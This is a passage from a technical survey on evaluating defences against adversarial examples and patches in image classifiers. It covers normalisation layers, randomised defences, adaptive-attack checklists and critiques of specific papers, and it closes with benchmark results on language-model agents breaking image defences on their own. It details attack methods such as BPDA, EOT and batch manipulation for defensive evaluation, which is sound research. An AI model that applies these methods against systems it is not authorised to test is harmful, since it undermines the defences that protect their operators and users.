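Equalisation can also mask gradients, because programs usually implement it with a lookup table of brightness levels, which has no useful derivative. An attacker can get around this with BPDA by approximating the table with a smooth curve.

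### What a patch can do to the rest of the picture

With fixed normalisation, a patch changes only the values it covers, but per-image normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation from the patched image, so the patch also changes every other value the network receives.

Suppose an image has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a patch covers 5% of it. Half of the patch is black and half is white, so the mean stays at 0.5. Each patch pixel is 0.5 away from the mean and has a squared distance of 0.25. If the uncovered part keeps its original mean and standard deviation, the new standard deviation is

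s′ = √(0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.5²) = √0.0505 ≈ 0.225

The network therefore receives the rest of the picture with 0.2/0.225 = 89% of its usual contrast. This percentage is lower for larger patches and for images with little contrast of their own.

| Patch, share of image | Contrast lost, standard deviation 0.2 | Contrast lost, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 11% | 33% |
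| 10% | 19% | 46% |
| 25% | 34% | 62% |

A white patch covering 5% of the first image lowers the contrast of the rest by about 10% and darkens it by 0.11 in normalised units. A plain grey patch raises the contrast of the rest by about 3%.

A loss of 11% would rarely change a label on its own, since ordinary changes in lighting are often larger. The patch's values shrink by the same factor, so the patch does not gain strength relative to the object. But the attacker can fade the whole object while using the patch's pattern to promote another class. In a dim or foggy scene, the fading may be strong enough to affect the label.

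The effect is more serious for certified defences. PatchCleanser's proof relies on one mask hiding the whole patch. If the system uses an image's own statistics to normalise it before applying the masks, the visible pixels depend on what the patch contained, and the proof no longer holds. The defender can avoid this by masking first and computing the statistics from the masked image, which is the same whatever the patch contained if the mask covers it. Fixed normalisation is safe in either order.

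### Experiments on normalisation under attack

Few published experiments seem to test input normalisation as a defence. A proper comparison would train the same network several times with each scheme, then attack every complete system from raw pixels with the same budget. The experiments by Ding and colleagues are similar in some respects but test something else.

Ding and colleagues made new versions of CIFAR-10 by pushing pixel values away from mid-grey, towards 0 or 1. A saturation level p controls how far:

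x̂ = ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) + ½

A level of 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite level makes every value 0 or 1. For each version, they trained one WideResNet normally and another with PGD at 8/255. The table shows some of the results, where robust accuracy is the accuracy under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
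|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Going from level 2 to level 8 raised robust accuracy by 35 points and lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by less than 2 points. However, the attacker in these tests changed the image after saturation. At level 8, raising a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 before saturation, a change of about 5/255, raises its saturated value from 0.31 to 0.69, a change of about 96/255. An attacker who alters the original photograph can therefore make changes that the tests did not allow.

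Ding and colleagues treat each version of the images as a separate dataset and do not present saturation as a defence. They argue that robust accuracy depends on how pixel values are distributed, even when people see the same objects. They found similar variation when they changed the images' exposure. A defender should therefore be careful about applying a benchmark result to images from a different camera.

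They also give a mathematical example in which rearranging the data leaves clean accuracy at 100% but greatly reduces robustness. Suppose an image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its class depends on whether its first value exceeds 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the class of only about 6% of images. An invertible map can rearrange the images so that the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. If each image has 3,072 values, an attacker with the same budget can then change the class of at least 92% of images.

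This is consistent with the argument that adversarial examples survive fixed normalisation. In that argument, the budget is measured on the original pixels whether or not the input is normalised, whereas here the attacker has the same budget on the rearranged input as on the original. An invertible step can change robustness only if the same step is not applied to the budget.

In one of their smaller experiments, Ding and colleagues used a linear change to reduce the contrast of black-and-white MNIST digits to 79% of the original. They retrained the network and kept the attacker's budget at 0.3. Robust accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 98.1% at full contrast. The two brightness levels were still 0.79 apart, so a change of 0.3 could not move a pixel past the midpoint between them. The result is therefore more informative about black-and-white digits than about normalising photographs.

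Reviews of defences do not fill the gap. NIST's taxonomy leaves normalisation out of its mitigations. Sen and colleagues describe a review by Chen and colleagues that has a category for "modifications to input data", but they cite no adaptive test of normalisation. That category is broad enough to include compression and random resizing, which adaptive attacks have defeated. Ding and colleagues used per-image normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks, following Mądry and colleagues, but both teams relied on adversarial training for robustness.

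## Normalisation layers inside the network

Most convolutional classifiers also rescale the numbers that pass between their layers. The usual method, batch normalisation, makes deep networks easier to train. It also affects how vulnerable the trained network is to attack. Batch normalisation is not itself a defence, but several teams have proposed modified versions of it as defences.

### How batch normalisation works

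A network in training processes its images in batches, often of 128. Each layer produces a number of channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern. For each channel, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the whole batch, then replaces every value h with

h̃ = γ · (h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

The small constant c prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its other weights.

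Suppose one channel has values of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for four images. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1.87, so the first image's value becomes −1.07 before scaling and shifting. Replacing the fourth image with one that has a value of 2 lowers the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.71. The first image's value is now −1.41, although that image has not changed.

During training, the network also keeps running averages of the means and variances. After training, it usually uses these stored averages, so an image's label no longer depends on the rest of the batch. The layer then just multiplies by one fixed number and adds another, and gradients pass through it normally. Engineers can merge the layer into the one before it, just as they can merge fixed input normalisation into the first layer.

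"Normalisation" as a reported defence may therefore refer to very different methods. Rescaling the pixels with fixed constants does not remove any adversarial examples. Replacing the normalisation layers and retraining produces a different network, which may be more or less robust. Computing the statistics from the test images makes each predicted label depend on the batch. Readers need to know which method was tested and where the statistics came from during the attack.

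### Does batch normalisation make networks more vulnerable?

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) report that batch normalisation lowers accuracy under adversarial and random noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. They used ordinary training for networks with and without the layer, and also tested pretrained ImageNet networks. The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, or 0.01 for ImageNet. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

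The table shows some of their results. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Fixup is a way of setting the initial weights that reduces the need for batch normalisation. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

| Network and images | Batch normalisation | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | No | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
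| | Yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | No | 91.7% | 77.8% | 40.3% |
| | Yes | 93.0% | 67% | 28.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Fixup instead | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
| | Yes | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | No | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| | Yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under PGD in every comparison, though by only 5 points for the WideResNet. Under random noise, it lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points on the smaller images but raised it by almost 5 points on VGG-16. The largest drop under random noise was on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted test images, where VGG13's accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 64.5% to 43.6%. Across all 19 kinds of corruption in that set, the layer raised the average error rate by only about 2 points.

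The attacks were also probably weaker than they look. Galloway and colleagues standardised the images, and if they applied the perturbation budget of 0.03 afterwards, it was only about 2/255 in pixel units. The results suggest that they did, since a budget of 0.03 on the original images would be almost 8/255, and an undefended network would be unlikely to keep 53% accuracy at that level. They say they did not intend the tests as a formal security evaluation.

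Their proposed cause is a loss of information. Batch normalisation gives every channel the same mean and variance in each batch, which removes differences that could help separate the classes. The learned scale and shift cannot restore these differences, because the same scale and shift apply to every batch. Stacking many such layers amplifies the effect. In an untrained 14-layer linear network with batch normalisation, two initially separate classes became mixed. Galloway and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis in which the layer makes gradients explode, so that small changes to the input have large effects.

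Depth seems to matter about as much as batch normalisation. With longer training on CIFAR-10, an 11-layer VGG with batch normalisation had 43.8% accuracy under PGD, while a 13-layer VGG without it had 40.3%. Removing batch normalisation from an otherwise identical network helped, but a defender choosing between architectures could lose that gain through other differences, such as depth.

Later studies report the same effect but explain it differently. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* attributes it to non-robust features, the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the effect to the stored averages. The network computes these averages from clean images, and adversarial noise shifts the internal values so that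 the averages no longer match them.

To test this, Awais and colleagues replaced the stored averages with statistics from the attacked test batch. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, although its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, a ResNet18's accuracy under PGD rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. Outdated averages may therefore be part of the problem, but replacing them recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. The change also makes the prediction for each image depend on the whole batch, and Awais and colleagues did not test an attacker who exploits that.

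Adversarial training reverses the ranking. In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense* (2022), Dong, Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of normalisation layer. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 47.7% with batch normalisation, 41.8% with group normalisation (which computes its statistics over groups of channels within one image) and 38.3% with instance normalisation (which treats each channel of each image separately). Results from undefended networks therefore give a defender who uses adversarial training little reason to remove batch normalisation.

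### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Batch normalisation can still interfere with adversarial training if a batch contains both clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, studied this with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They trained it with 30 attack steps per batch and tested it against 2,000-step PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong class.

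When each training batch held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, accuracy under attack was 20.9%. Removing the clean images raised it to 39.2%, which is surprising because the network saw the same adversarial images in both cases. The accuracy of the network trained on both kinds of image also kept falling as the attack took more steps, while the accuracy of the one trained only on adversarial images levelled off.

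Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and adversarial images have different internal statistics, so a single mean and variance fits neither. They therefore gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each kind of image, and shared all the other weights. After training, the two sets had clearly different averages, with larger means and variances in the adversarial set.

| Training images | Normalisation set used in the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
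|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Single set | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial only | Single set | – | 39.2% |
| Both | Single set | – | 20.9% |
| Both | Clean set | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Adversarial set | – | 38.3% |

The network with two sets of normalisation layers nearly matches each specialised network, but the 79.3% and the 38.3% come from different sets. An operator does not know whether an incoming image is clean or adversarial, and so does not know which set to use. Using the adversarial set for every image would probably lower clean accuracy. Adding a detector to choose the set would give the attacker another component to fool.

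The result is more useful as advice on training. Anyone who mixes clean and altered images in one batch, as Rao and colleagues did with patches, should check whether the shared statistics are reducing robustness. Making the layers behave the same way in training and testing also raised the accuracy of the network trained only on adversarial images from 39.2% to 42.2%.

### RobustNorm

Awais and colleagues designed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

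y = (x − μ)/rᵖ

Here r is the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch, and p is 0.2 in their experiments. They chose r because it reacts strongly to outliers, which they associate with adversarial noise. The layer computes r from the test batch. One version also computes μ from that batch, while another uses a stored mean.

The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for the first version.

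| Network | Layer | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | Batch normalisation | 49.10% | 20.80% | 12.74% |
| | RobustNorm | 78.71% | 72.28% | 29.17% |
| VGG16 | Batch normalisation | 63.60% | 51.52% | 30.13% |
| | RobustNorm | 83.56% | 79.28% | 50.10% |

For the ResNet38, the gap between PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack is 8 points with batch normalisation and 43 with RobustNorm. The wider gap does not prove that gradients are masked, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change any one pixel, so some of its successes may fall outside PGD's budget.

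Masking is still a plausible explanation, because RobustNorm could produce saturated outputs, which hinder attacks that use cross-entropy but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss. If all the values in a channel become 10 times larger, batch normalisation with batch statistics cancels the increase. RobustNorm's divisor grows only 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6-fold, so its output still grows 6.3-fold. Over many layers, this could produce very large class scores.

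The effect of larger attack budgets is another possible sign of masking. Once the budget exceeded 0.05, a ResNet20's accuracy under PGD dropped to zero with batch normalisation but stayed well above zero with RobustNorm.

The paper reports only standard attacks, not adaptive ones. A better test would run APGD with a margin loss and the same budget as PGD, add Square Attack, and compute every gradient through the range as well as the mean. It would also attack a single image in an otherwise clean batch, since the published figures could depend on the other images in the batch. Until RobustNorm passes such a test, its 72.28% is weak evidence of robustness.

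### Choosing the layer at random

Dong and colleagues' defence, Random Normalization Aggregation (RNA), randomly selects the type of each normalisation layer every time the network runs. In the CIFAR-10 version, each of a ResNet-18's 20 normalisation layers can be either batch or instance normalisation, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths through the network. An attacker computes noise using one path, but the network will almost certainly use a different one to classify the image.

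Dong and colleagues combine this with adversarial training. They compute the noise on one random path and update the weights on another. They chose batch and instance normalisation because adversarial examples transfer relatively poorly between them. The table compares the result with an adversarially trained network that uses only batch normalisation.

| Attack on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Batch normalisation | RNA |
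|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 84.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 52.16% | 60.69% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.69% | 65.61% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.46% | 84.45% |
| DeepFool | 0.35% | 76.73% |

With batch normalisation, AutoAttack reduces accuracy further than PGD does, as it should, but with RNA it leaves accuracy 5 points higher than PGD does. The headline improvement of almost 18 points under AutoAttack therefore reflects the attack's weakness against RNA more than RNA's robustness.

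DeepFool searches for the nearest class boundary and stops just beyond it, which is enough to fool a fixed network. It probably fails on a random network because the boundary has moved by the time the network classifies the image. Croce and Hein left their boundary-seeking attack, FAB, out of their tests of random defences for this reason, and averaged each result over five runs.

In their supplement, Dong and colleagues report 78.58% under what they call an adaptive attack. This attack is ordinary PGD that stops the first time the network misclassifies the image. They acknowledge that it is relatively weak, and no part of it was designed to overcome the randomness.

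The obvious adaptive attack is EOT over many random paths. Dong and colleagues cite EOT but do not report using it. The million paths hinder it no more than the many combinations in Xie and colleagues' random resizing, although RNA should do better than that defence because the network is also adversarially trained. Accuracy could plausibly fall to around 50%, close to the figure for batch normalisation alone.

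*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tests systems that pick one of three networks at random for each image. The networks were trained to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them, but none was robust individually. ARC, an attack built for random ensembles, beat the standard attack APGD on all three kinds of ensemble, and by large margins on two. A standard attack can therefore miss weaknesses in a random ensemble when adversarial examples transfer poorly between its networks.

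A later paper by Ma, Dong and Xu, two of whom helped invent RNA, does not settle the matter. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* repeats RNA's original figures and proposes a defence with random weights. On a ResNet-18, that defence's accuracy was 69.48% under PGD and 73.56% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack, the stronger attack, again did less damage. The paper reports no attack with averaged gradients.

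### Clipping strong features to stop a patch

The rationale for limiting the size of internal values is clearer for patches, because a patch can outweigh the rest of an image by producing very large values at a few positions (see the section on making patches). *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a layer that limits these values.

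At each position (i, j), a convolutional network holds a list of channel values, f. The layer computes the L2 norm of each list and the average norm n̄ over all positions. It then shortens any list whose norm is more than α times the average:

gᵢⱼ = (fᵢⱼ/‖fᵢⱼ‖) · min(‖fᵢⱼ‖, α · n̄)

Suppose that the feature vectors at 45 positions in a 7 by 7 grid have a norm of 1, and that a patch gives the other four a norm of 10. The patch then accounts for 47% of the sum of the norms. The average norm is 1.73, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 1.91, and clipping reduces the patch's share to 14.5%. Clipping doesn't change the direction of the vectors, so the patch still supports its target class, but less strongly.

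Yu and colleagues place the layer after each main block of a trained network. They then run the training images through the network to update its batch normalisation averages, without retraining the weights. For ResNet-50, the layers add about 5% to the computation.

They tested it against universal patches covering 5% of each image. The attacker optimised each patch with the defence in place, to make the network classify images as "toaster". The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under Brown and colleagues' attack. The clipping results use α = 1.1.

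| Defence | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, patch | Inception v3, clean | Inception v3, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 77.9% | 0.4% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 69.8% | 1.0% | 75.0% | 1.2% |
| Digital Watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| PatchGuard | 67.0% | 33.8% | 74.8% | 28.8% |
| Feature-norm clipping | 73.3% | 59.6% | 74.3% | 59.6% |

Clipping also combines well with patch training. Under attack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 had 54.7% accuracy with clipping alone, 46.9% with Wu and colleagues' patch training alone, and 68.0% with both.

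These tests are better than those of RobustNorm and RNA because the attacker knew about the defence and included it in the gradient, but harder tests are possible. When the attacker made a separate patch for each image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.6% (with α = 1). A patch four times as wide as it was high, which affects more positions, reduced it to 55.4%. Yu and colleagues did not search for the worst patch location, although such a search made a large difference on Rao and colleagues' traffic signs.

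The limit also depends on an average that the patch itself raises. If the four patch positions in the example had a norm of 100 instead of 10, the limit would rise to 10 and the patch would regain its 47% share. Clipping in earlier layers makes such values harder to produce, but not impossible. Clipping therefore reduces the effect of a patch without guaranteeing a correct label. PatchCleanser does guarantee one, but for a smaller patch and with much more computation.

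### Updating the statistics for noisy images

Random noise from a camera sensor affects every image in a similar way. Suppose it raises a channel's standard deviation from 1 in training to 2 in testing. If the normalisation layer uses the mean and variance stored from training, the next layer receives values spread twice as widely as those it learned from. Recomputing the mean and variance from the noisy test images restores the usual spread.

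This corrects the mismatch but does not remove the noise. In the example, the noise raises the variance from 1 to 4, so only a quarter of the variance comes from the picture. The network receives values on the scale it was trained on, but they carry less information about the picture.

The method works well on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. In *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) report that the method lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2%. This measure sets the error of AlexNet, an older network, at 100%, so it is not the share of images misclassified. Nado and colleagues (2020) also found gains on corrupted images, but less benefit when the images differed from the training set in more natural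 ways.

The operator needs enough images to estimate the statistics, and the images have to be varied. Awais and colleagues found that accuracy with batch normalisation collapsed when they computed the statistics from very small test batches. If a camera records the same stretch of road for a minute, the new statistics reflect that road as well as the sensor noise.

An attacker who controls part of the batch can exploit this. Suppose one channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of 100 images. The attacker submits 10 of these images and raises their value in that channel to 10. If the other 90 keep their original statistics, the batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 3.1. Normalisation then changes a value of 0.5 in another user's image to −0.16, where before it would have stayed at 0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step,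 which removes that part of the evidence.

The attacker does not alter the other user's image, so a noise budget on that image offers no protection. This attack is impossible if the network uses stored averages. An operator who wants the protection against sensor noise can reduce the risk by computing the statistics from trusted images taken with the same camera, then keeping them fixed while classifying images from outside.

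## Testing whether a defence holds

The papers on RobustNorm and RNA report high accuracy under standard attacks, but neither defence was tested against an attack designed to defeat it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that loose testing has often held back progress, even against small perturbations. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-tested existing defences. Anyone who wants to use a published defence may therefore have only its inventors' results to judge it by.

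### Eight steps, in order

1. Write down the budget in pixel units, before any normalisation, along with what the attacker wants and knows. A tester who applies 8/255 to standardised values by mistake makes the attack about four times too weak. If the defence claims to improve robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing it on small rotations and shifts, common corruptions and increasingly strong random noise, without training on any of them.

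2. Attack the whole pipeline, from the raw image to the final label, because a real attacker has to get past every filter and detector in it. The defender should publish the trained model and a one-line script that runs the complete defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they tested in 2018 as they did attacking them. If a defence can reject images, the tester should also report how many clean images it rejects, since a detector that rejects everything is never fooled.

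3. Run a standard suite such as AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and often finds failures that a single attack misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The choice of attack can also change the ranking. A WideResNet was 2.4 points ahead of a small transformer under PGD, but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

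4. Raise the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the steps as a check, and at least ten random starts. At 8/255, attacks that move each value by 1/255 at a time generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one defence needed a million. No realistic attacker can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.

5. Add attacks that do not use the network's gradients. One should use the scores, as Square Attack does, and another only the label. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the border between two classes to find a smaller change. For a transfer attack, the best substitute is usually the same network without the defence. These attacks should break very few images that survived the gradient attacks, and any they do break may point to gradient masking. They are less informative about random defences, which often defeat gradient-free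 attacks.

6. Design an adaptive attack. The tester first has to find out why the earlier attacks failed. With a random defence, it helps to fix the random numbers and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. The tester can also remove the protective parts of the defence. A network that still looks robust without them suggests that the attack is broken. Any new attack should be tried on a network known to be weak, because a faulty attack makes every network look robust.

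7. For patches, search over locations and sizes. Rao and colleagues' undefended traffic-sign classifier looked fairly safe with the patch fixed near one corner, but failed on almost every image after a search. Optimising a patch at every position would take too long, so a tester can first use Wu and colleagues' grey-rectangle search to find the most damaging ones. The sizes should include some larger than the defence was built for, to show how quickly protection disappears.

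8. Save the attacked images and check them in a separate script. The script should compare each image with the original in pixel units and run it through the unmodified defence. Zhang and colleagues recommend this after a bug let their own attack exceed its budget. For a patch, the script should confirm that no pixel outside it has changed. If the attacker would upload a file, the tester should save the images in that format, because rounding to whole brightness levels can undo very fine changes.

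AutoAttack alone is not enough for step 3 if the defence interferes with the attacks in it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

A defence can pass all eight steps and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that following it without thought may do more harm than good. Defenders can still reasonably be expected to find most weaknesses themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, breaking a defence now rarely requires a new idea, only the rigorous use of known techniques.

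### Scoring image by image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 images. The network classifies 40 of them correctly under attack A and 38 under attack B. The table shows how the results overlap. Images that the network misclassified without an attack also count as broken.

| | Survives attack B | Broken by attack B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives attack A | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| Broken by attack A | 7 | 53 | 60 |
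| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The robust accuracy is 31%, because an attacker can try both attacks on each image and use whichever works. Reporting only the 38% accuracy under the stronger attack would overstate robustness by 7 points. The error is larger when the attacks fail on different images.

Scoring each image by its worst result also makes defences easier to compare. If one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B, a defender cannot tell from the separate scores which to choose. The combined score gives each defence one figure for a given budget.

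A defence needs a separate score for each kind of attack budget. According to *Auto-ART*, the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 models against 9 attacks at 20 strengths each, and worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing. This is a useful warning to an operator who expects many kinds of attack, but it does not refute a defence that claims to withstand only one.

Random defences can fail by chance. If a defence misclassifies an image 5% of the time whatever the attacker does, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A tester who counts any error as a successful attack would therefore underestimate the defence. It is fairer to save the final image, classify it many times with fresh random numbers, and report the average accuracy.

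### How many images to test

Even a perfect attack gives only an estimate if the tester uses a sample of images. If the robust accuracy is p and the sample has n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table shows what this means for a defence with 11% robust accuracy. The last column gives the range that would contain about 95% of results from repeated samples.

| Images tested | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
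|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 points | 5% to 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 9% to 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 10.4% to 11.6% |

Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 10.9% for the multi-resolution defence on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Their stated uncertainty of 2.4 points is the variation between repeated runs on the same images, so it excludes variation from the choice of images. The sample was large enough to show that accuracy was far below the 61.8% under AutoAttack, but too small to reliably distinguish a defence at 11% from one at 15%.

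Testing two defences on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose their robust accuracies are 52% and 50% on 1,000 images. With a separate sample for each defence, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. With the same images for both, the standard error is about 1.0 point if their results differ on only 100 images, with the first defence correct on 60 of those and the second on 40.

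A larger sample does not correct for a weak attack. Running PGD on 10,000 images can produce a precise estimate of robust accuracy that is 50 percentage points too high. If computation is limited, it makes sense to develop the attack on about 100 images and then run the finished version on 1,000 or more. Tuning an attack on the test images is legitimate, unlike tuning a defence on them, because each success is a real adversarial example however the tester found it.

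### Certificates and attacks together

The true robust accuracy on a set of test images lies between the share that a certificate proves robust and the share that survives every attack tried. For example, if 700 of 1,000 images survive every attack and a proof covers 620 of those, the true figure is between 62% and 70%. Only the 80 images that survive without a proof are undecided.

The two methods also check each other. If an attack breaks a certified image within the stated budget, there must be an error in the proof, the code or the budget check. (Some certificates are probabilistic and allow a small, stated chance of failure.)

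PatchCleanser provides such a certificate for patches. For noise, the corresponding method is randomised smoothing. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the defender trains a network on noisy images, then classifies many noisy copies of each new image, perhaps 1,000, and combines the predictions. In the standard version, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common label wins. If the network gives that label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no change with an L2 norm below

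R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ. Shifting the image by δ also shifts the centre of the noise, which can lower the label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) at worst. This stays above one half as long as the L2 norm of δ is less than R.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. On CIFAR-10, this covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, which is three times R, so the certificate covers an L-infinity budget of only about 2.7/255. More noise can increase R, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p and clean accuracy. The defender must also estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

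### PatchBlock and the eight steps

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against patch attacks for small devices such as those in cars and cameras. It divides the image into overlapping chunks and measures how much information each shares with its neighbours. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that picks out unusual data, then flags suspicious chunks. The defence simplifies these chunks, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, before passing the image to the classifier.

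The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under Brown and colleagues' patch attack, measured on a laptop.

| Classifier | No patch | Patch, undefended | Patch, with PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.45% | 62.05% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% |
| Vision transformer | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.90% |

The paper carries out some of the steps well. It assumes an attacker who knows both the network and the defence, and it tests two established patch attacks on both convolutional networks and a transformer. The results without the defence also show that the attacks worked.

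However, the paper reports no attack designed to get past PatchBlock, although its threat model allows one. It notes only that adaptive attackers "may reduce robustness margins". It also leaves out the patch size, any search over locations, the effect of more steps or restarts, and clean accuracy with the defence switched on. Without the patch size, a reader cannot tell what budget the 68.65% refers to.

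An adaptive attack would not be hard to design. The attacker could add a term to the loss that penalises patches for sharing an unusual amount of information with their surroundings, using a smooth approximation of the shared information. BPDA with the identity function as the approximation should also work, because the defence keeps most of the information even in the chunks it flags. Averaging gradients would handle any randomness in the decision trees.

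The paper's comparison with earlier defences is also uneven. It lists feature-norm clipping at 59.6%, the accuracy Yu and colleagues measured when the attacker had optimised the patch with the defence in place, whereas PatchBlock's 68.65% comes from an easier test. It lists Local Gradient Smoothing at 53.86%, although Yu and colleagues had reduced that defence's accuracy to 1.0% on the same network. Carlini and colleagues advise using the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for an earlier defence, because the original figure is wrong once a stronger attack exists.

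Sampling error also matters because the runner-up in the comparison has an accuracy of 67.10%, 1.55 points below PatchBlock's. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper's ImageNet tests are multiples of 0.05%, which would be consistent with samples of 2,000 images and a standard error of about 1 point. On the smallest device, PatchBlock's accuracy with ResNet-50 was 66.0%, below the runner-up's.

The results therefore show that PatchBlock removes much of the effect of patches that weren't designed to defeat it, but not how it would perform against the attacker in the paper's own threat model. The earlier failures of Digital Watermarking and Local Gradient Smoothing suggest that its accuracy against that attacker would be much lower.

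*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar defence with the same gap, since it leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The defence blurs the regions that most influence the network's prediction. The paper reports 94.4% to 96.0% accuracy on patched images that had all fooled the undefended network, compared with 90.3% to 92.2% for PatchCleanser. The researchers also seem to have chosen the defence's settings on the test images, because the table of trial settings contains the same figures as the final results. PatchCleanser's slightly lower accuracy is worth more to a defender, because many of its correct predictions would come with a proof of robustness.

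### Agents that break defences unaided

Designing an adaptive attack has so far required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can do it alone. These agents write and run code, read the results and decide what to try next.

The team searched 612,495 papers and found 211 suitable image defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google course, rewritten as exercises to be easy to analyse. The agent can receive the paper, the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, or 0.3 for MNIST. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

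Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published newer results later that year in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The table combines results from both versions. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
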